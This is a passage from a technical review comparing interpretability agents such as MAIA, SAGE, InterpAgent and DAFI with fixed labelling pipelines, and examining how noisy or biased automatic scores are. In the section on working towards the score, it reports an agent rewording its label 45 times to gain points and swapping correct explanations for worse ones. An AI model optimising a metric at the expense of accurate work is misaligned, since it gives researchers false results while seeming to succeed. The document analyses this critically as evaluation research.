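| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | misleading | 0.705 |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 22 | misleading | 0.757 |
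| GPT-4V with preset images | 23 | misleading | 0.690 |
| MILAN | 23 | misleading | 0.786 |
| MAIA | 22 | misleading | 0.837 |
| ℓ1 regularisation, tuned | 147 | balanced | 0.830 |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 22 | balanced | 0.865 |

With the neurons MAIA selected, accuracy was over ten percentage points higher than the original model's. Nearly half of that improvement came from narrowing the 512 neurons to 50, before MAIA did anything. The rest came from MAIA's choice among the 50. Using fewer neurons can't explain this part of the improvement, because the other selections of about the same size did worse on the same data.

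The balanced data consisted of 320 images in which breed did not correlate with background. Ordinary regularisation on these images reached 0.865 using the same number of neurons as MAIA, so someone who already knows about the backgrounds and can collect a few hundred balanced images doesn't need an agent for this task. MAIA came close without any balanced images, which would be useful when nobody has identified the false clue.

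The most revealing comparison is between MAIA and GPT-4V with preset images, because MAIA runs on the same model. GPT-4V chose neurons that did slightly worse than an average random selection when it couldn't run new experiments, but almost 15 points better when it had MAIA's tools. The preset images usually showed a breed and its background together, so they gave GPT-4V little evidence about which one activated the neuron, whereas MAIA could generate images of the same breed against a different background.

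The researchers say that MAIA often tested all four breeds in different surroundings. A pipeline could generate all such images for every neuron too, since four breeds on four backgrounds make only 16 combinations. MAIA's advantage was that nobody had to tell it to vary the background, although the prompt's explanation of spurious neurons may have led it to do so.

The figures for MAIA, MILAN and GPT-4V each come from a single selection of neurons. Results varied by about 0.05 between random selections, which is also the gap between MAIA and MILAN, so luck could account for part of that gap. Luck is less likely to explain the much larger gap between MAIA and GPT-4V.

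MAIA also looked for biases in a classifier's outputs. In MIT CSAIL's example, MAIA found that ResNet-152 was likely to misclassify black labradors, which suggests a bias towards yellow ones. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe this work as exploratory and say MAIA found only broad categories of failure.

### How MAIA goes wrong

Some of MAIA's mistakes come from its tools. The editing model sometimes removes the wrong object or changes too much of the picture, and the image generator may draw a flag when prompted for a flagpole without one. If MAIA doesn't detect the error, it bases its conclusion on the wrong image. The researchers reduced the problem by instructing MAIA to replace objects instead of removing them, but some errors remained.

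Other mistakes come from MAIA's own decisions. Rott Shaham and colleagues show a case in which MAIA generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more than any of the dataset exemplars did. MAIA then stopped testing and wrote an overly specific label based on that one image. Any of the scene's properties, such as its colour, texture or lighting, could have caused the activation, and a few more images would have helped to separate them. The researchers call this mistake confirmation bias, and also warn that MAIA draws conclusions from small samples.

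The written rule that tells MAIA to keep going when activations are low doesn't prevent this mistake, because the activation here was high.

The description tool was meant to reduce confirmation bias by using a new instance of GPT-4V that has no access to MAIA's hypotheses. But MAIA chooses when to use the tool, and the researchers observed it doing so when earlier hypotheses had failed or the images were complicated. A first guess that seems to work is therefore less likely to get an independent check, even though confirmation bias does the most harm in that case. A pipeline could require the check before accepting any label.

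Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA still needs human supervision. They also warn that if MAIA finds no problem in a model, this is not evidence that there is none. An agent that stops early may not have run the experiment that would have exposed a problem.

### What the comparisons leave open

MAIA did better than MILAN on both real and synthetic neurons, but the two systems differ in several ways at once. MAIA has a newer and more capable model, can make its own images, sees more evidence and chooses its experiments. Any of these could have improved the labels. The other comparisons hold more of these things constant:

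| Comparison | Same language model? | Same evidence? | What the agent could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA and MILAN | no | no | generated and edited images |
| MAIA and GPT-4V with preset images | yes | no | generated and edited images |
| FIND agent and single-pass baseline, both with ten inputs | yes | only at the start | further inputs |

In every row, the agent gets extra evidence and can choose what that evidence is. The GPT-4 and GPT-4V results are good evidence that new experiments can help, but they don't show that the agent has to choose them one at a time.

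Neither study includes a baseline between the two designs, which would help to separate the effects. GPT-4V could look at the dataset exemplars, write prompts for twenty test images all at once, see the activations and then write a label. It would have the same model, tools and number of images as a MAIA run of that size, but it could not choose new images after seeing the activations. If its labels were as good as MAIA's, the open loop would be unnecessary for those neurons. If MAIA's were better, the difference would measure what the later choices added.

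### Older models, newer agents

The studies used models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-4V and Llama-2), and today's are far more capable. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often a current agent would invent outputs or misread its data. Switching to a newer model would not show what caused the improvement over MILAN, because that depends on how the researchers designed the comparison.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, which builds on MAIA and can run on a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA can use several blocks of code in one experiment and reuse variables from earlier ones, whereas MAIA had to fit each experiment into a single function.

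*AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA with a shorter prompt for models that run on a researcher's own computers. The agent is prompted to run small experiments of one to three images or edits at a time. It can stop when it is confident of its answer, but after 25 rounds the program sends it an instruction to conclude.

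## How far the scores can be trusted

Most comparisons between designs, including the one in which MAIA beat MILAN, rely on automatic scores. *DECODE* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures in automatic labelling, notes that different scoring methods can rate the same explanation differently. Readers judging these comparisons therefore need to know how much a score can change when the label stays the same, and whether a high score depends on the label at all.

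### Twenty passages or a hundred

A detection score works like an opinion poll. If a label would let the scorer sort 80% of all possible passages correctly, and the test uses *n* of them, the sampling error is:

standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*)

For a label with an expected score of 80%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 20 passages and 4 points with 100. About 95% of results fall within two standard errors, so the label could score from 62% to 98% on 20 passages, or from 72% to 88% on 100.

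Now suppose a rival label has a true accuracy of 75%. If each label is tested on its own 20 passages, the worse one will score higher more than a quarter of the time. But if one method's labels are five points better on each of 250 features, the errors mostly cancel out, and the average gap has a standard error of less than one point. The average can therefore show which method is better even when 20 passages are too few to show which label is better for a particular feature.

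Averaging only removes errors that vary independently between features. If the scorer is too lenient, or the program draws easy passages for every feature, adding features doesn't correct the error.

### The same features in different pipelines

To measure how much the set-up of a pipeline affects its scores, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, labelled and scored SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied one choice at a time:

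- the text they searched for passages (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the draw, meaning which 10 of a feature's 100 most strongly activating passages they used (five random draws)
- the model that wrote the explanation (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases)

They also compared three types of SAE, because researchers often use these scores to decide which type is best. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used a score called purity, which checks whether a feature's strongest activations fall on passages that fit the label. The table gives each choice's share of the variance, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

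| Score | Text | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Type of SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38%, 39% | 50%, 47% | 5%, 5% | 4%, 5% | 2%, 3% |
| Detection | 60%, 46% | 20%, 17% | 11%, 9% | 8%, 13% | 1%, 15% |
| Fuzzing | 48%, 29% | 11%, 8% | 11%, 6% | 29%, 57% | 0%, 0% |
| Purity | 24%, 23% | 63%, 62% | 7%, 9% | 7%, 5% | 0%, 1% |

The shares are approximate, since the experiments didn't combine every choice with every other. Even so, the type of SAE mattered far less than the four pipeline choices together. Some of the variation between texts may be legitimate, because a feature for computer code could correctly get a different score on Wikipedia. But the scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. Variation from the draw of passages is harder to justify, since all the passages come from the same feature's top 100 in the same text.

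These are the results of the five draws for two Pythia features, with the average simulation score of all 239 features in the last row:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 13746, simulation | −0.316 | 0.401 | 0.707 | 0.451 | −0.155 |
| Feature 13746, detection | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Feature 2208, simulation | 0.251 | 0.729 | 0.498 | −0.008 | −0.177 |
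| Feature 2208, detection | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| All features, average simulation | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |

The five labels for feature 13746 were all about formal or technical writing, but the one that scored −0.316 described sections of academic papers and the one that scored 0.707 described technical questions from forums. The labels could therefore account for part of the difference in scores. That is much less likely for feature 2208, whose labels from draws 1, 2 and 4 all begin "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" but scored 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the passages used for scoring.

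The last row of the table shows an error that averaging did not remove. If the features' errors were independent, the average over 239 features would typically change by only a few hundredths between draws, but it ranges from −0.124 to 0.522. The Apertus averages also rank the five draws in the same order. Each draw seems to have raised or lowered most features' scores together, so a study that used one draw could have reported almost any average in this range.

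The size of these swings may be partly due to how the researchers measured simulation. They describe it as a prediction for each token, but in the prompt they published, they ask for one number per passage. That would leave far fewer values to correlate than in OpenAI's method and make the score noisier.

Detection scores moved much less. The test used 10 activating and 10 inactive passages, so each passage counted for 0.05, and feature 13746's range of 0.50 to 0.65 is a difference of three passages. But most features scored close to 0.6 in every draw, so even small changes could reorder them. The researchers measured the consistency of the scores with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and they count anything below 0.5 as poor. Between draws, the correlation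 for detection was only 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus.

Simulation did no better at ranking features. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as two random sets of ten would. A researcher choosing features for closer study would probably have chosen different ones from a different draw.

The scores agreed much better when the passages stayed the same. The intraclass correlation for detection was 0.75 on Pythia and 0.85 on Apertus with a different explainer, and 0.82 and 0.93 with reworded explanations. This is encouraging for comparing agents with pipelines, because researchers can score both sets of labels on the same passages.

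Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed (0.24 and 0.27), and the researchers advise against using it alone. However, their average fuzzing scores were all between 0.51 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A typical label in the study by Paulo and colleagues scored 0.76. If nearly all labels score close to chance, there are few real differences between them for repeated tests to measure consistently. The low reliability may therefore be due to this version of the test rather than to fuzzing in general.

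### High scores without the explanation

A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for regularities in the test data that would let a simple rule score well without the explanation. The table gives balanced accuracy for fuzzing, where guessing scores 0.5, and correlation for simulation, where guessing scores about 0.

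| Test data | Regularity | Rule that ignores the explanation | Language model with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, fuzzing | the middle token is marked almost only in correct examples | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, fuzzing | wrong examples have more marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Delphi, fuzzing | every wrong example has a mark at the same position | 0.978 | not available |
| OpenAI, simulation | the five most activating passages come first | 0.227 | 0.160 |

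The Neuronpedia figures come from 1,001 stored runs on 500 random features of GPT-2 Small. Neuronpedia cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which puts the peak on the ninth token 91% of the time. The marks in correct examples therefore nearly always include the ninth token. In wrong examples, a program chooses the positions at random, but it restarts the random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks keep falling in the same places and almost never on the ninth token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked gets nearly everything right.

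Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. When the marks in the wrong examples are placed randomly, the middle-token rule scores 0.88 and is no longer clearly ahead of the language models. The rule based on the number of marks doesn't depend on their positions.

There is little evidence that the language models used these shortcuts. GPT-4 never received the order of OpenAI's passages. On Neuronpedia, each of three scorers correctly answered at least 14 of its 16 examples where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer. But the scorers tended to be more accurate on features where counting the marks worked well, so Chen leaves open whether they used the count.

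Chen also built test passages with the peak at a random position. On these, a commercial model called Jev had a simulation score of 0.331 with the right explanations but only 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled between features, so it was clearly using the explanations. A model trained on data with shortcuts may rely on the shortcuts much more. Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's passages without any explanations, and it still scored 83% as high as the same model trained with explanations.

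Chen tested whether the choice of passages changes which explanation scores highest by having Jev score 105 explanations of 49 features on both Neuronpedia's passages and the new ones. The same explanation scored highest on both sets for 36 features, compared with about 24 expected by chance. The top explanation changed for the other 13, but it changed about as often between two halves of the same set of passages, so sampling error could explain the disagreement. A pipeline that writes several explanations and keeps the one that scores best will therefore often keep the wrong one if it uses about ten passages per feature.

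### Scores that reward the wrong label

More passages reduce noise, but they don't fix a score that favours the wrong kind of explanation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
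| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", because both labels fit every image that activates the neuron. Precision gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores too, because every image that fits them activates the neuron. Intersection over union divides the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either or both, so labels that are too broad or too narrow score lower.

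Oikarinen and colleagues ran two checks on 18 measures used to score labels. They started with correct information about which inputs fit a concept, then either removed half of the matches at random, as if the label were too narrow, or added false ones, as if it were too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five measures passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and a measure based on the precision-recall curve. Correlation failed when they calculated it on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, as OpenAI usually did.

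Another measure that failed was the difference between a neuron's average activation on inputs that fit the label and on those that don't. Rott Shaham and colleagues used a similar measure to compare MAIA with MILAN. A label that covers only half of the images that activate a neuron scores almost as well as a complete one, since the average activation over that half can be just as high. MAIA's higher scores therefore show that its labels predicted strongly activating images, but not that they covered everything the neurons respond to.

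Labels that are too broad can also pass if the test passages are too easy. He et al. describe a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, while texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. A test with random inactive passages would probably include too little text about web development to expose the mistake.

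A stable score can still be biased. Detection was the most stable score in the tests by van der Ben and colleagues, but it compared strongly activating passages with random ones, so it could favour the same broad label every time. The researchers say they tested whether the scores are consistent, not whether they measure interpretability.

### What a fair comparison needs

To compare an agent with a pipeline, researchers need test inputs that neither has used. This is easy to get wrong even with a fixed pipeline. Chen found that Delphi had already shown the explainer 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature, because it drew both samples with the same seed.

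*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter design, with separate sets of articles for writing and testing explanations. Each feature gets up to 50 activating passages, 50 random inactive ones and, as Paulo and colleagues suggested, up to 50 inactive passages on which a similar feature is active. Two language models write the explanations, and each tests the other's. Chen recommends publishing every score alongside the result of the best rule that ignores the explanation. Running the same test with shuffled explanations shows how much of the score depends on the explanation.

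Researchers also need to repeat the comparison with several draws of passages, scoring both designs on the same passages each time. They should also run the agent more than once per feature, because it may choose different experiments. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating scores with caution if, between repeats, the intraclass correlation is below 0.5 or the highest-scoring features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance.

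Both designs should have the same language model and the same budget of model calls, test inputs and attempts at a label. Suppose an agent tries five labels with a true accuracy of 80% each, tests each on 20 passages and reports the best result. If the errors are independent, that result will average about 90%. A pipeline that gets one attempt will average 80%, although its label is just as good. Testing the agent's final label on fresh passages removes this false advantage, but the agent still benefits from having more attempts, which the pipeline could have been given too.

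Finally, the comparison should include the feature's effect on the model's output. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that one explanation can describe many features, and cites the objection that an explanation may predict activations without predicting what happens when researchers intervene on the feature. Researchers can test this by amplifying the feature, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did. Such tests don't yet scale to millions of features, and they also have sampling errors. Even a useless label passes the amplification test a third of the time, so one trial per feature reveals little about any single label.

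## Agents compared with pipelines at labelling features

The simplest way to compare an agent with a pipeline is to give both the same language model and score their labels for the same features. In autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne did this in a project for the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a mentored research programme. Their pipeline was Delphi, the library that Paulo and colleagues released. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote and scored the labels for both the agent and the pipeline.

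### What was wrong with Delphi's labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne began by checking Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an SAE trained on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. By their criteria, a good label covers most of a feature's activations, takes one or two short sentences, survives attempts to break it with edge cases, has clear limits, and mentions any clear effect on the output. Nineteen labels (38%) failed:

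| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | a long list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input when the feature is mainly about the output | 7 | a feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words for a pattern that 14 words could describe |

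The other factually wrong label is a real case similar to the invented television example. Delphi attributed the activations to the word "on", but the feature responds to nouns related to television.

The 38% depends on the researchers' judgment of what a label should contain. Delphi doesn't check a feature's effect on the output, so it could hardly have avoided the seven faults in the second row. The other faults affect 12 labels, or 24%.

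### An agent with a tool for each fault

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent with tools to address these faults. It could see passages from the whole range of activation strengths, and similar passages that don't activate the feature. It could look for the feature's effects on the output by listing the tokens the feature promotes, or by steering the model (amplifying or suppressing the feature while the model writes). It could also score a draft label during the investigation.

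The most useful tool let the agent test a hypothesis by writing four kinds of new text: sentences that should activate the feature, sentences that should not, pairs that differ only in the supposed trigger, and edge cases designed to disprove the hypothesis. The agent tested one feature, which responds to recorded evidence, with sentences about music videos and found that "video" alone did not trigger it.

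In early versions, the agent made useful observations but left them out of the final label, because later results had pushed them far back in its context. The researchers added a tool for saving observations and retrieving them at the end, which consistently improved the labels.

On some features that Delphi had mislabelled, including the television one, the agent found the right description. But its average scores on 27 features were no better than Delphi's:

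| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The 2.2-point gap between Delphi and the agent is too small to show that either is better, given how much such averages can change when different passages are sampled.

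The agent's and Delphi's scores also correlated strongly across features (0.81). Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as a sign that the two methods wrote similar explanations. It could also mean that some features are easier to label than others with either method.

### Why the experts scored lowest

The human experts were interpretability researchers who could test prompts and steer the model through Neuronpedia. They wrote their labels to meet the five criteria, yet scored 16 points below Delphi on average. (The summary of the study gives a larger gap because it compares the experts' detection score, 58%, with the other methods' averages.)

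Parkhamchuk and Payne explain that a feature's strongest activations often suggest a clean pattern, while the weaker ones, over 98% of the total, are much noisier. The experts added qualifications to cover the weaker activations, and the scorer had trouble applying the longer labels.

In at least one case, the scorer was clearly wrong. Delphi's label for feature 1, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, so nearly all the activating passages must have contained that phrase and nearly all the others must have lacked it. The experts' label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Every passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the experts' label, so the extra phrases could lower the score only if they appeared in a large share of the inactive passages, and they are rare in ordinary text. The scorer probably misinterpreted the experts' label, which specifies the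 word in each phrase that activates the feature instead of just listing the phrases.

The experts' label for feature 7, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. Guessing would score about 50%, so the scorer was misclassifying most passages, even though the label had been accurate when the researchers tested it by hand.

The experts were less than two points behind on the embedding score, which doesn't require a language model to apply the label as a rule. This fits the idea that the scorer was the problem, but it is weak evidence because the embedding score agreed poorly with human ratings in the tests by Paulo and colleagues.

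### Working towards the score

The agent rarely used the steering tool, although the researchers had built it for the fault that automatic methods miss most consistently. Findings from steering didn't raise the agent's detection or fuzzing scores and could lower them. For the feature that anticipates words related to applications, the experts' description of its effect on the output scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. About 15% of the features were of this kind.

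In one run, the agent tested four theories in five rounds of experiments. It then rephrased its label 45 times, trying to improve the score by 2%, without running another experiment. In several other runs, it found a correct explanation partway through and replaced it with a worse one. As the researchers improved the agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's, because the scorer rewarded that style.

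A simple script did better than either the agent or Delphi. It tried several strategies for writing a label and kept the highest-scoring label. This also works towards the score, but without the risk of forgetting evidence or abandoning hypotheses. Parkhamchuk and Payne don't present the script's labels as better explanations, and they say that every approach they tried ended up gaming the scoring method. They give no figure for the script's advantage, some of which may be luck from picking the best of several noisy scores.

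### A score ceiling, a weak agent or a biased score

Parkhamchuk and Payne offer their results as weak evidence of a ceiling on the scores. On this view, many SAE features have no clean description in a sentence or two, so better investigation can't raise the score much. They grouped the features by token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its most common token:

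| Token concentration | Features | Delphi | Agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 89.5% | 91.6% | 70.0% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 87.2% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 77.6% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 76.2% | 74.2% | 59.5% |

Both automatic methods scored lower on features with many different triggers, as we would expect if there were a ceiling. But we would also expect this if Haiku had trouble applying complicated labels, even accurate ones.

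The experts' results don't support a ceiling on scores, which would stop good labels from scoring higher but wouldn't explain why careful labels scored 16 points below Delphi's. The script's success also suggests that there was room for improvement, unless its advantage was all luck. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) also provides some evidence against a ceiling. It tested agents on hard-to-interpret features and reports 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing automatic methods. One of these features had seemed opaque to the researchers until an agent connected it with conceptual parallelism.

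The agent also had weaknesses that better design could fix: it forgot results and kept refining bad hypotheses instead of starting again. A stronger model might make these mistakes less often, but it could still neglect steering if steering didn't raise its score. A biased score is therefore the best-supported explanation for the experts' result, and a biased score combined with a weak agent is the best-supported explanation for the tie with Delphi. Researchers could test this by having people sort passages using the experts' labels. If people did much better than Haiku with the same labels, the problem would be the scorer.

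### SAGE and newly written sentences

Agents have done better than pipelines when the score depends on new sentences. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts with ten top-activating passages from Neuronpedia and proposes four hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the agent writes a test sentence and measures how strongly it activates the feature. It then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or keeps it and tries another sentence. A final review can trigger more tests up to three times before the agent combines the accepted hypotheses into a label.

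The existing Neuronpedia label for one feature in the model Qwen3-4B was English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", which didn't activate the feature, and narrowed the label to the end of "can't". Another Neuronpedia label, for a feature in Gemma-2-2B, mentioned locks in multithreaded code. SAGE confirmed that the feature was active on locks in several programming languages, and found it inactive on a sentence about turning the lock on a door.

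Han and colleagues compared SAGE with single-pass labels in Neuronpedia's style. GPT-5 wrote both sets of labels from the same starting passages. They sampled ten features from each of four layers in three models, 120 in all, and used two scores. Generative accuracy, which He and colleagues also used for SAEExplainer, measures how often sentences written from the label activate the feature strongly. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on dataset passages with high, medium and low activations. These are the averages over the four layers:

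| Model | Generative: single pass | Generative: SAGE | Predictive: single pass | Predictive: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE roughly doubled generative accuracy overall but raised predictive accuracy much less. On Qwen, generative accuracy more than doubled while predictive accuracy barely changed.

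The generative test closely resembles SAGE's own investigation, in which the agent writes sentences to fit its hypotheses and keeps the hypotheses whose sentences produce strong activations. SAGE's score is still meaningful, because the scoring sentences are new and a label that reliably leads to activating sentences is useful. But the single-pass baseline has no step for testing its label before scoring.

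Generative accuracy also favours narrow labels, as it did with SAEExplainer. Predictive accuracy falls when a label misses triggers that occur in the test passages. The smaller gain in predictive accuracy may therefore better indicate how much more of each feature SAGE's labels explained.

Han and colleagues didn't test what the loop contributes. Their ablation varied the number of initial hypotheses, and predictive accuracy rose only from 0.648 with five to 0.667 with fifteen. As in the MAIA study, no baseline wrote all its test sentences in one batch, so we can't tell whether SAGE needed to see its earlier results before choosing later sentences.

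### InterpAgent and the best of five labels

InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, starts with a label written in one attempt and revises it up to four times. In each round, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It measures the activations, looks for weaknesses in the label and proposes a revision.

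The system then ranks the labels on seven measures. Four are versions of detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding. The fifth is a language model's rating of each label out of ten, and the last two are a p-value and an effect size comparing the activations on the two sets of prompts. The label with the best average rank comes first.

A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the backbone, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The paper concludes that refinement consistently outperforms the single-pass baseline.

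But these percentages compare one baseline label with the best of four revisions. Suppose all five labels were interchangeable, with the revisions no better or worse than the original. Each would have a one in five chance of scoring highest, so the best revision would beat the original 80% of the time. This holds even if the labels' scores are correlated.

The appendix gives the share of features on which each label came first:

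| Model and layer | Features | Baseline | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
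| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| Five interchangeable labels | | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The baseline came first on 62 of 300 features with Gemini, where chance would give 60, and on 10 of 60 with Claude, where chance would give 12. Neither result is evidence that the revisions improved the labels. With GPT-4o mini, the baseline came first almost twice as often as expected by chance, so a typical revision probably made the label worse.

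The chance figure would be lower if the agent often stopped early. With only two revisions, for example, a revised label would win 67% of the time by chance. But the fourth revision won about as often as the others, so most runs probably reached it.

The ranking has other weaknesses. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of test inputs. According to the agent's instructions, the ranking tool gets its passages from Neuronpedia, where the agent also looks for evidence when it proposes a label. The p-value and effect size differ between labels for the same feature, which could happen only if the labels were tested on different prompts. A label could therefore rank higher because its prompts were easier. The fuzzing measure marks one or two random tokens in each activating passage and counts how often the scorer agrees that they caused the activation, which rewards a label vague enough to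 fit any token.

In individual cases, the agent can evidently find a condition that the single-pass label missed, but it can also add conditions that don't help. For one feature, the single-pass label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, and all four revisions added that the text was informal French. For another feature, the single-pass label about medical research ranked above all four revisions, which had added details such as hyphenated words and Spanish word forms.

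A fairer test would compare the baseline label with one revised label, chosen before scoring, on inputs that were not used to produce either label. Two equally good labels would then each win half the time.

### Linking the input to the output

The SPAR agent had little reason to study how features affect the output. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) designed an agent called DAFI that must describe what activates each feature, which words the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia, so DAFI describes the connection as tourism leading to specific places.

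Each description has its own score:

- **Input** combines the share of sentences that activate the feature when they should with the share of near misses that leave it inactive.
- **Output** measures how much of the change caused by amplifying the feature fits the description.
- **Functional** is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the evidence supports the connection.

Suppose amplifying a feature raises the scores of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "table" by 1, and lowers the score of "fierce" by 1.5. The description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase, so its output score is 0.83. "Words that describe animals" covers the same increase but also fits "fierce", so it loses 1.5/6 and scores 0.58.

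DAFI first runs nine fixed steps to produce and score the three descriptions. If a score is too low, the agent diagnoses the problem, chooses a repair and repeats only the steps affected by that repair, for up to ten rounds. For instance, if near misses activate the feature, the agent can add exclusions to the input description and write harder test sentences. The agent chooses which evidence to collect and how to change the description, while people decided the steps, the pass marks and a list of typical repairs in advance.

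Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with SAGE, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' TokenChange method, and Anthropic's general coding agent Claude Code. DAFI and Claude Code both ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Method | Features | Input | Output | Functional | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | – | – | 0.80 million |
| TokenChange | 100 | – | 27.8% | – | 0.005 million |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 0.76 million |
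| Claude Code, restricted | 25 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 2.8 | 3.08 million |
| Claude Code, unrestricted | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13.30 million |

The first two comparisons give DAFI an advantage because it receives these scores while it works, revises its descriptions to raise them and reports the best round. SAGE and TokenChange don't get this feedback. TokenChange also bases its label on random passages, while DAFI's output score measures what happens in text that activates the feature.

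DAFI's input descriptions scored 82.1% on average before any refinement, already higher than SAGE's. Refinement added another nine points. On a larger set of 250 features, refinement raised the output score from 32.5% to 69.5% and the share of features that passed every test from 8% to 80%.

Some of that improvement may be luck, because a label that fails gets another attempt. The published averages are consistent with a test of five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, where a label passes if it is right about at least four in each group. A label that is right about 70% of all such sentences has a 28% chance of passing, and three attempts with labels of that quality have a 63% chance of producing at least one pass. Liu and colleagues could measure how much the refinement helped by scoring the final descriptions on new sentences, or by running the fixed steps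 ten times without any diagnosis and keeping the best result.

### More guidance or more freedom

The comparison with Claude Code is more even, because Claude Code had the same steps, pass marks and access to the scores as DAFI. But its instructions gave no fixed procedure for repairs, so it had to work out what to change. Without a budget limit, it passed every test on 19 of 25 features (76%), close to DAFI's 80% on the larger set, but used about 17 times as many tokens per feature. In this case, guidance mainly reduced the number of tokens the search needed.

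The restricted version was supposed to have the same budget as DAFI, but it always finished its first round and used four times as many tokens as DAFI on average. It probably had only one round on most features, so its low scores are weak evidence of what an unguided agent could do with several rounds.

DAFI also saves successful repairs as notes, called skills, and uses them on later features. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of these notes on a fixed set of 50 features that had not contributed to them. Without notes, DAFI passed every test on 58% of the features. With notes from 120 other features, it passed every test on 92% and needed an average of 2.4 rounds instead of 4.0. Both versions could benefit from repeated attempts, so luck is a less likely explanation for the difference here. Most of the improvement came from the notes on the first 20 features.

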